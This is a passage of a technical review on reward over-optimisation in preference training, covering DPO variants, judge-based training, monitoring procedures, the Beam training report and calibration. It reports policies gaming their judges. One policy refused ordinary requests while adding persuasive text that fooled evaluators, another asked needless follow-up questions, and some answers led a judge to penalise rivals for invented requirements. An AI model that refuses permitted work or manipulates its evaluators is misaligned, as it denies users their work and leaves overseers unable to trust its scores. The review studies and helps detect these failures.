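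The usual training statistics did not predict over-optimisation. For DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no relation to the policy's win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, which disappeared when the researchers compared models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best held-out preference accuracy could easily pick one whose win rate had already started to fall.

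Summary length accounted for only part of the over-optimisation. Length explained more of the variation in implicit reward in smaller models and in runs with a tighter KL budget. Adding a length correction to the loss improved length-adjusted win rates, but over-optimisation remained and may have become worse.

With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the position of any single peak is uncertain. The consistency across losses and model sizes is more convincing than any single peak. Rafailov and colleagues also found similar curves when they trained Gemma2-2B on a dialogue dataset with DPO and SLiC.

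More recent experiments are narrower. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes earlier work in which both online and offline methods over-optimised, offline methods more severely. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared offline DPO with online GRPO at four values of $\beta$, measuring how often the model kept to a required output format on unfamiliar prompts. DPO broke down at low $\beta$, while GRPO kept to the format every time, even with no KL penalty. Very large values of $\beta$ also caused format errors. Format errors are easy to detect and may be a much cruder failure than a gradual loss of quality, so this result supports the displaced-probability explanation more than it confirms the KL curves.

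### What the loss leaves open about unseen answers

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the many policies that fit the same pairs equally well, and illustrate it with three answers. Suppose the reference policy writes A and B 45% of the time each and C 10% of the time. One labeller prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared either with C. DPO's loss on the two labels is

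$$-\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m)$$

which is smallest at $m = 0$. That requires only that A and B have the same probability as each other. The policy can leave everything as it was, stop writing C altogether, or write C almost always, and the loss is 1.39 each time.

They list the extreme policy, which always writes C, among the exact solutions. Strictly, it is a limit, because the loss contains the logarithms of the probabilities of A and B, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined. If A and B each have probability $\varepsilon$, the loss is 1.39 for every positive $\varepsilon$, however small.

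The loss permits the outcome in the example, but training on these two labels alone would not produce it. Training starts at the reference policy, where the margin is 0 and the gradients from the two labels cancel, so a step on both at once would leave the policy unchanged. The risk is that updates on other pairs can raise C through the shared weights, and the loss on these two labels would not counteract that.

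Rafailov and colleagues tested preference training on a small recurrent network that chooses among three options three times in a row, giving 27 possible sequences. They first trained it on three sequences and then on a single preference between two of them. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, substantial probability moved to sequences outside the data, often concentrating on a few of them. Repeated DPO runs gave different results, as one would expect if the loss doesn't determine a single solution. Real datasets contain far more than one preference, but they also cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

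A scalar reward model trained on the same two labels would have no more information about C and might overrate it. But RLHF would then sample C from the policy, score it with the reward model, and apply a penalty for the policy's change, which offline DPO never calculates. The KL divergence from the reference policy is $\log 10 = 2.3$ for a policy that always writes C and zero for one that leaves the probabilities unchanged.

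### When preferred answers become too likely

Conversely, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that a policy can get worse while it becomes better at reproducing the preferred answers. They call this *likelihood over-optimisation*. They plotted quality against the probability of the preferred answers, rather than against distance from the reference policy as Rafailov and colleagues did.

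The researchers trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback and on a second set of more than 100,000 preference pairs. They used DPO, IPO and a version of SLiC with an extra term that keeps preferred answers likely. They then used a leading reward model, which had not been used in training, to compare the policies' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chatbots.

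Neither making preferred answers more likely nor widening the likelihood gap between preferred and rejected answers reliably raised the win probability. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps after about 1,000 steps coincided with worse performance. A curve fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. The curve's additional coefficient means it always fits at least as well as the line, but an improvement of that size suggests the relation is actually curved.

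Policies that gave preferred answers a high probability recalled facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower probability wrote more varied text and did better on new prompts. This complicates the case against likelihood displacement, since some fall in the probability of preferred answers is useful and the best amount depends on the task.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct way to protect the preferred answers is to add an ordinary supervised loss, $-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$, which falls as those answers become more likely. According to Shi, Land and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron both used it to stabilise training and preserve formatting. Xiao and colleagues compared it with several other changes to DPO. The first two columns below give the share of GPT-4-judged comparisons that a 2.8-billion-parameter model won against the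 model it was trained from. The third gives a sentiment score for film reviews written by a smaller model.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 69.3% | 0.617 |
| DPO with a supervised loss | 69.4% | 65.3% | 0.627 |
| DPOP | 73.0% | 68.8% | 0.632 |
| CPO | 73.1% | 72.3% | not given |
| f-DPO | 66.2% | 60.2% | 0.615 |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 73.5% | 0.645 |

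The supervised loss helped slightly with film reviews and hurt on the other two tasks. CPO also adds a supervised loss but beat DPO on both of those tasks, so it matters how the loss is added. DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep the preferred answer at least as likely as under the reference policy, gave mixed results. Cal-DPO's own developers ran this comparison. The results are final scores, so they don't show whether any method delays the point at which quality starts to fall. Another drawback of a supervised loss is that it trains the policy to copy the dataset's preferred answers even when they are only marginally better than the alternatives.

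Another proposal replaces or supplements the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so an answer that becomes a thousand times as likely adds only 6.9 to the log-ratio. A chi-squared penalty grows with $z$ itself. If the penalty is the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, the same derivation as before gives an implicit reward of $\beta(z + \log z)$, again up to a constant for each prompt. At $\beta = 0.1$, raising the preferred answer's probability 20-fold and leaving the rejected answer's probability unchanged is enough for a win probability of 0.9, whereas DPO required a 3.5-billion-fold change.

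With the added term, the two cases in the earlier example also have different losses. Log-ratios of +2 and −3 now have a loss of 0.26, while −5 and −10 still have a loss of 0.47. The term does not fix the three-answer example, where the probabilities of A and B can still shrink together without increasing the loss. These results follow from the formula and don't show how well a policy trained this way performs. Changing the divergence does not always improve performance. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, f-DPO, a family of losses that replaces KL with other divergences, did worse than DPO on all three tasks in the table above, though slightly better on GSM8K and IFEval. This is only indirect evidence about the chi-squared version.

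The evidence for early stopping is clearer. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs with small $\beta$, stopping after a quarter of the data would often have produced a better policy with a quarter of the computation. But the best stopping point varies, and developers can't identify it from the loss or the preference accuracy, so they need an independent judge of the policy's answers at each checkpoint.

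Shi, Land and colleagues suggest two warning signs that are easier to compute, since they need only the policy's probabilities for the next token. The first is the entropy of the ten most likely tokens, which measures how evenly probability is spread among them. As preferred answers become less likely, this entropy normally rises because the probabilities of other tokens are getting closer to those of the tokens in the preferred answers. If it starts to fall, other tokens have become more likely than those in the preferred answers. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which means the policy is choosing unlikely tokens more often and may switch language in the middle of an answer. They report that both signs predicted declining performance under different kinds of regularisation. Neither could detect a policy that writes fluent, confident answers that people like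 less.

Sampling new answers from the policy addresses the cause more directly. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theoretical result that offline methods need data covering the answers of every policy they might consider, while online methods need data covering only the best policy's answers. Their survey describes a hybrid, HyPO, that keeps DPO's loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's new answers. In the three-answer example, that penalty would remove the tie and favour the reference policy's probabilities.

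*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* tries to get a similar effect from old data by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write. The approach relies on the old answers still being plausible for the policy, and it can't supply information about kinds of answers that aren't in the dataset.

Developers can also have a judge label new pairs between rounds of DPO. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) combined this with three changes to the loss, aimed at wrong labels, over-optimisation and excessive length. In each of three rounds, a pairwise judge with 8 billion parameters labelled the policy's new answers, and the policy was trained on these together with half of an existing dataset. The full combination had a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0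 than online DPO alone or with any one of the changes. A final win rate gives little information about how quality changed during training. Labelling new answers also requires a learned judge, whose mistakes the policy can exploit.

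## Detecting over-optimisation when training against a judge

Developers cannot detect over-optimisation from training rewards alone, so they need ratings from a gold evaluator often enough to see when the training judge starts to disagree with it.

### A monitoring procedure

Before training, developers set aside several hundred prompts, choose a gold evaluator and collect answers from fixed opponents, such as the starting model and another chatbot. They then repeat these steps throughout the run:

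1. Save a snapshot of the policy and have it answer the held-out prompts.
2. Have the training judge and the gold evaluator separately compare those answers with the opponents' and with earlier snapshots', in both orders.
3. Convert each evaluator's verdicts into its own set of ratings.
4. Record the KL divergence from the reference policy, the average answer length and how many answers repeat the same lines.
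5. Have people read a random sample of the answers.
6. Stop if the gold rating stays well below its best for several snapshots, and go back to the best one.

The gold evaluator is useful only if it doesn't share the judge's mistakes. Researchers usually pick a much larger model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the size gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for the judge to capture fully. But a larger model can still share the judge's mistakes, especially if both models come from the same family or the judge learned from the gold evaluator's labels. Using a model from another family reduces this risk, and using human raters reduces it further.

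Snapshots have to be frequent enough to locate a peak. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) evaluated policies every 10 training steps, which gave 47 snapshots in a typical run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) evaluated them every 300 steps in runs of 6,000.

The ratings can use the Elo scale from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. If two snapshots have ratings $R_i$ and $R_j$, the predicted chance that the first one's answer wins is

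$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. As with scalar rewards, the zero point is arbitrary and differs between evaluators, so only changes within each scale are informative. If a snapshot has a judge rating of 1,800 and a gold rating of 800, that doesn't mean the judge overrates it by 1,000 points.

In a clear example from one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the judge would prefer the answers from step 460 to those from step 320 72% of the time, while the gold evaluator would prefer them only 15% of the time.

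A single drop in the gold rating is not a good reason to stop, because ratings are noisy. With 1,000 independent comparisons against an equally good opponent, the standard error is about 11 points, and with 250 it is about 22. Real swings can be larger. In the last ten steps of the same run, the gold rating fell by 76 points, while another policy's in the same experiment rose by 128. A workable rule might be to stop once the gold rating has been at least 50 points below its best for five snapshots in a row, with both numbers adjusted to the noise in the developers' own ratings.

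The rating of the highest-rated snapshot also tends to overstate its quality. If 47 snapshots were equally good and each rating had an independent error of 11 points, the highest-rated one would still appear about 25 points better than average. Developers should therefore test the chosen snapshot again on fresh prompts.

The other measurements help to explain a change in the ratings. Developers can estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the log-ratio of each answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Length and repeated lines are very easy to measure. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates the exploitation of surface features, such as length or flattery, from manipulation of the judge itself. Simple counts can detect much of the surface exploitation,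 but somebody usually has to read the answers to detect manipulation of the judge.

### Accurate judges that train worse policies

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of pairs. Raychev and colleagues used creative writing and Qwen3 models to test whether training against a more accurate judge produces a better policy.

The researchers first fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. This model, the gold evaluator, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label nearly 22,000 further pairs, and trained two judges on these labels at each of five sizes: 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One judge was trained by supervised fine-tuning to give only a verdict. The other was trained with GRPO to write out its reasoning first, and was rewarded when its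 verdict matched the gold evaluator's.

Policies were then trained against the judges by *online DPO*. At each step the policy writes two new stories per prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and the DPO loss updates the policy. Pairs are dropped if the winner changes with the order.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the bare-verdict judges on fixed pairs at every size, but training with them usually produced worse models. The table shows the lead, in gold Elo points, of the best snapshot trained with a bare-verdict judge over the best one trained with a reasoning judge.

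| Policy size (billions) | Judge size (billions) | Lead of bare-verdict judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 | 4 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 | 8 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 | 14 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 | 4 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The bare-verdict judges did better in seven of the eight settings. Their average advantage over all eight was 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals exclude zero, but the intervals reflect only the uncertainty in the comparisons, not the variation between training runs. The settings are also not independent tests. Half of them use judges with 4 billion parameters, so a quirk of one reasoning judge could affect all four.

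Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak rating to their final snapshot, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. Some of each fall is noise, because the peak is the highest of several noisy ratings. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, larger policies declined sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smallest near the end. A training length that suits a trial with a small model may therefore be too long for the full-sized model.

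More training can also make a judge less useful. The researchers saved a reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than the later one with 82.3%. This compares only two runs, but it is a reason not to pick the final judge by default.

The DPO loss suggests one reason why accuracy is a poor guide. Let $\Delta$ be the log-ratio of the answer the gold evaluator prefers minus the log-ratio of the other answer. If the judge labels the pair the wrong way round, the gradient of the loss $\ell$ changes by

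$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla_\theta \Delta$$

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Mistakes that push the policy in unrelated directions largely cancel, but mistakes that always favour the same kind of ending add up, so a judge that makes fewer but more consistent mistakes can do more damage. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure it.

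Larger bare-verdict judges led to higher peak gold ratings, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the peak was 1,488 for a judge of the same size, 1,549 for one with 8 billion parameters and 1,719 for one with 14 billion. But among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one (1,507 against 1,451).

A lower $\beta$ also raised the gold rating, from a peak of about 380 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1,122 at $\beta = 0.002$, although offline DPO over-optimised early when $\beta$ was small. The difference from offline DPO may be due to new labels on the policy's latest answers, but these runs were also short. The study gives no safe limit for the KL divergence because the saved values were smoothed and some were negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be. Developers who want to monitor KL should keep the raw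 value for every snapshot.

### Repetition and the limits of the gold rating

When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the best-rated stories from the bare-verdict run began with the same line. The gold evaluator could not detect this because it compares two stories for one prompt at a time, so an opening that seems fresh in one story can win every comparison. Counting repeated lines across prompts is the easiest way to detect the repetition, so it belongs in the procedure alongside the ratings.

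The gold ratings have other weaknesses. No people rated the policies' stories, and the gold evaluator's 79% agreement with Reddit votes on human-written stories does not show that it can judge machine-written ones. It was also a bare-verdict Qwen3 model, so it may have shared more preferences with the bare-verdict judges. The two types of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the results don't show that reasoning itself caused the harm.

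Raychev and colleagues ran a small check in which another judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, compared the best snapshots from two of the settings. This judge preferred the bare-verdict policy's story in 42 of 80 cases (17 of 40 with the smaller judges and 25 of 40 with the larger ones). They call the result inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%. But the gold ratings for those two settings imply about 60 wins out of 80, or 75%, which is well above that interval. The check doesn't settle which type of judge is better, but it suggests that the gold evaluator exaggerated the difference.

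### When the policy also fools the gold evaluator

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite result about reasoning in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave only a score, while others learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning and were then trained further with GRPO.

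Every policy trained with a score-only judge eventually over-optimised. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this, and a KL penalty did not prevent it. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold ratings kept rising along with the training rewards.

When the researchers read 100 answers from one of the policies trained with reasoning judges, they found over-optimisation that the ratings had missed. The policy consistently refused ordinary requests and added text to persuade the evaluator that refusing was correct. The gold evaluator scored these answers highly, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. A person checking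 a few of its essays would have noticed at once that it had refused to write them.

The researchers repeated the experiment with judges that compared two answers. They rewarded each answer according to the share of other answers in its group that it beat. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold evaluator on 94.8% of fixed pairs and the bare-verdict judge on 90.0%. Training with the bare-verdict judge led to severe over-optimisation. Training with the reasoning judge again produced high gold ratings through manipulative text, some of which led GPT-4.1 to mark down the other answer for failing to meet requirements the user had never set.

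This is direct evidence that comparing answers does not by itself prevent reward hacking and can create new ways to exploit the judge. The evidence comes from one policy and one size of judge, because pairwise training took about six times as long. The judges also compared the policy's answers with each other rather than with a fixed anchor, so the experiment does not test Pairwise-RL.

The two studies may conflict less than they seem. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without the gold evaluator's reasoning to imitate. Policies trained with these judges over-optimised, although the smaller judge agreed with the gold evaluator almost as well as its counterpart that had imitated the reasoning (85.1 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement). Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges in a similar way, with a gold evaluator that wrote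 no reasoning. In both studies, the policies with the highest gold ratings were trained with judges that worked the same way as the gold evaluator. Such a judge may train the policy to produce whatever that evaluator rates highly, even when the rating is mistaken.

### Human checks in the training of Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company used these checks on Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters, of which about 23 billion are active for each token. To make Beam more helpful in conversation, Reflection trained it with GRPO and a generative judge that compared each answer with a fixed anchor answer. The judge assessed nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly against the new answer to strongly in favour. Reflection converted these verdicts into rewards between 0 and 1.

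The method resembles Pairwise-RL, but the reward is a graded verdict instead of a probability. Reflection tried two alternatives. Scores for single answers used only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. Rewards based on the judge's preference logits, the raw values behind its verdict probabilities, saturated during training, so answers that were barely or no better than the anchor received almost the maximum reward.

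The second problem is expected from an overconfident judge, and it counts against the assumption that verdict probabilities make well-scaled rewards. The first is harder to interpret, because GRPO cancels a uniform narrowing of the scores but not the noise in them, and a separate penalty on a fixed scale has more effect when the differences between scores are small. Reflection subtracted such a penalty, proportional to answer length, because the judge preferred longer answers. It gives no results for policies trained with the rejected rewards, so the size of the benefit from rejecting them is unknown.

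Reflection kept the two answers in the same order for every comparison on a prompt, which halves the number of judge calls. If position bias adds the same amount to every reward in the group, subtracting the group mean removes it. But with only five verdicts, a strong bias in favour of the new answer could push both a good and an excellent answer to the top verdict, and subtracting the mean wouldn't restore the difference between them.

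The first version of this recipe over-optimised. Beam's rating in Reflection's internal tests peaked early and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge. The second version used a stronger judge and better anchors, and its rating levelled off early. The third also corrected specific exploits, and its rating rose throughout training. One of these exploits was asking needless follow-up questions, a habit the policy had picked up from other training tasks. Reflection added one grader that penalised this kind of padding and another that penalised unwarranted refusals and requests for clarification. It set the strength of each penalty by how often the grader's flags matched human labels. Since each version changed several things at once, the runs don't show which change mattered most.

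Reflection regards new human labels on the latest answers as its main protection against over-optimisation. Every two weeks, five annotators compared each of the policy's answers to 200 to 300 prompts with another model's answer. Reflection used these labels to recalibrate both the judge used in training and a separate judge used for internal tests. Even an accurate judge would have gone out of date, because people's priorities shifted as the answers improved. Coverage mattered most in weak early answers, while focus became more important later.

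At the end of training, the internal tests predicted that people would prefer Beam to another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. If that comparison used about as many prompts as the regular labelling rounds, its standard error would be around 3 percentage points, so a match this close is partly luck. The comparison is still better evidence than a gold model's rating, because people made the final judgements.

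Reflection also tried to predict which bad habits would spread. Let $f$ be the share of answers that show a habit, $L$ its log-odds, and $g$ the number of standard deviations by which its rewards exceed those of other answers in the group. The predicted rate of change is

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2c\,g\,f(1-f)$$

where $c$ is a constant fitted to one earlier run. A habit with a positive $g$ spreads, and one with a negative $g$ dies out. At the same $g$, the log-odds rise five times as fast when half the answers show the habit as when 5% do. A rare exploit can therefore go unnoticed for a long time and then take over quickly. The gold ratings in Liu and colleagues' experiment followed a similar pattern, rising slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a sudden jump in both ratings is a good moment to read some answers.

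Developers can estimate $f$ and $g$ before training from a few dozen groups of scored answers. In 318 of Reflection's runs, predicted reward gains correlated with actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast. But developers can't measure an exploit in advance if none of the sampled answers contains it.

### Preference data and the KL budget

Training a judge on more comparisons should allow more optimisation against it before quality falls. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how much more. Gao and colleagues had earlier varied the amount of data but found no clean formula for its effect.

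Suppose the gold rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ random answers is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, and only a fraction $p$ of them suit any particular prompt. However well developers use the data, it can't help them find anything much better than the best of those $2pM$ answers. Separately, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $K$ cannot gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together, these limits give roughly

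$$\text{gain} \;\lesssim\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}}$$

A well-chosen dataset and policy can provably come within a constant factor of this limit. If $K$ is much smaller than $\log(pM)$, the policy improves less than the data allows, and if $K$ is much larger, further optimisation can only exploit the judge's errors. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from $3.6\sigma$ to $5.0\sigma$, so 500 times as much data allows only 40% more improvement.

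To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold evaluator and trained scalar models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. They measured the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling could reach with each model. For the smallest models, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$ itself. A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the larger models and noiseless labels, statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$. The results therefore support sharply diminishing returns more strongly than they support the exact formula.

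Each prompt in this experiment had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results show the value of adding prompts, but the experiment didn't test adding more comparisons on the same prompts. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from the starting model instead of training policies, and they used no human labels.

The KL budget from this formula does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, which Gao and colleagues found uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the judge learned from 1,000 comparisons, but the gold reward did not collapse until the KL divergence passed about 200, far above $\log 1{,}000 \approx 6.9$. Developers can use the formula to judge how much to change the budget when they collect more data, but they still have to find its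 starting value by monitoring a run.

### Retraining the judge between rounds

Developers can also add new labels to the judge's training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that a reward model can become miscalibrated at high rewards, because it learned from the starting policy's answers, few of which were very good. In *iterated RLHF*, developers collect labels on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. This is slow and expensive because, unlike the alternating updates in *Mutual-Taught*, it needs outside judgements each time.

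Wolf and colleagues studied four such rounds in a small simulation. The policy had 410 million parameters and the scalar reward model had 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters provided the labels. They repeated almost every experiment with eight random seeds, far more than most studies of this kind use.

Each round of retraining brought the reward model closer to the gold model, although most methods gained little after the third round and some over-optimisation remained. Training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked best. Using only the latest 1,000 comparisons was less effective but still clearly better than a single round. Since the first reward model also had 1,000 comparisons, that improvement must come from labelling newer answers, not just from having more labels.

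Keeping the old reward models was less useful than keeping the old labels. Averaging the rewards from all rounds, or averaging the models' weights, did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), averaging the rewards came close to matching the results from pooling all the labels.

Of the ways compared to start the policy in each round, going back to the original fine-tuned model was the most reliable. A policy that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement on average but could not recover the runs that had over-optimised badly. A better judge may therefore fail to repair a policy that has already over-optimised, which is a good reason to keep early snapshots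 of the policy.

Average rewards hid part of the remaining problem. Wolf and colleagues put the rewards from both models on a common scale and compared their whole distributions. In every round, the distributions drifted apart again as the policy moved further from its starting point, even in later rounds when the averages stayed close. Disagreement about the highest-scoring answers matters most, because training makes those answers more common. Developers can check for it without the full statistical method by having the gold evaluator, or people, examine the answers the judge rates highest.

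## What preference training does to the policy's own confidence

A policy can write answers that people like even when its confidence is a poor indicator of which answers are right. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace the first observation of this to OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the model was well calibrated after pretraining but not after RLHF. That comparison covers every step of post-training, so it cannot show how much of the damage comes from preference training. Later studies separate the steps, and their results are less uniform.

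### Measuring a policy's confidence

On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually measure the policy's confidence by taking the probabilities it gives the answer letters and rescaling them to sum to 1. If the policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.54, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the rest to other tokens, its confidence in A is 0.54/0.60 = 0.90.

The policy's confidence is harder to measure in free text, because the probability of the same advice is split between wordings such as "Six minutes" and "Boil it for six minutes". Multiplying token probabilities also penalises long answers. Taking their geometric mean instead can make long answers look too certain. For example, a 14-token answer gets a confidence of 0.95 if its first token has probability 0.5 and the rest have probability 1. Another option is to ask the policy "Is this answer correct?" and read the probability of "Yes".

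Developers can also ask the policy to state its confidence as a percentage or a score from 0 to 10. The policy generates this number as text, so training can change it without changing which questions the policy answers correctly. Alternatively, developers can sample ten answers and count how many agree in meaning, but this takes more computation and cannot detect an error that the policy repeats every time.

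These measures can disagree on a single question. A policy might recommend six minutes in seven of ten samples, assign a probability of 0.4 to the first word of its answer, and state that it is 95% sure. If it reasons before answering, the probability of its final answer letter also tends towards 0 or 1, as does the probability of a judge's verdict.

ECE measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC (also called AUC) measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A policy that always claims 100% confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy, so its ECE improves whenever it gets more answers right.

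### Judges that prefer confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to each of a set of answers from RewardBench. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that score, reward models rated the more confident copy higher, even if labellers had rejected the answer.

The bias persists in newer models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer had the hedge.

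Human labellers' choices may be a source of this bias. The labellers were biased against hedging but don't seem to have favoured emphasis. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports an average reward of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. In the preference data, emphatic phrases were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%).

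To test whether the bias reaches the policy, Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO on 20,480 prompts. In a second run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts also asked for a confidence score, which the ordinary reward model could reward. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence when the policy answers without reasoning first.

| Training | SciQ | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
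|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.093 | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| PPO | 0.068 | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 0.096 | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PPO-M | 0.027 | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |
| PPO-C | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.332 |

Ordinary PPO lowered ECE in 9 of Leng and colleagues' 12 Llama settings (six datasets, with and without reasoning), although they write that it made calibration worse. Higher accuracy explains much of the drop. On GSM8K with reasoning, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, and both ECE values are close to those of a policy that always states 100% confidence. When Mistral-7B answered directly, PPO raised ECE on five of six datasets, but by less than 0.02.

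The run with confidence prompts is a better test of the mechanism. Its ECE was higher after PPO than before on all four datasets in the table. On CommonsenseQA, ECE was 0.222 and accuracy was 77.5%, so the policy's stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every question. AUROC on that dataset fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

PPO-M and PPO-C are two remedies. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on answers that labellers chose and low stated confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

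$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ a running average of such scores, and $s$ the stated confidence between 0 and 1. An answer 1 point above average gains 0.8 if it comes with 90% confidence, and one 1 point below average loses 0.8.

Neither remedy lowered quality much. On MT-Bench, PPO scored 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7. But although PPO-C's ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.046, its AUROC was only 0.58, about the same as before PPO. The policy's stated confidence was close to its accuracy on average, but was not much better at distinguishing correct answers from mistakes. The formula gives the policy little incentive to improve this. Because it is linear in $s$, the best confidence to state is always 0% when the expected score is below average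 and 100% when it is above.

PPO-M's confidence comparisons also work with DPO. When Leng and colleagues added them to the DPO loss for Mistral-7B, ECE on GSM8K with reasoning fell from 0.418 to 0.189 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.72. Ordinary DPO on the same extra data reached an ECE of 0.346, so the data alone accounts for some of the improvement. The Arena-Hard score rose from 13.4 to 15.9.

### Losses that concentrate probability

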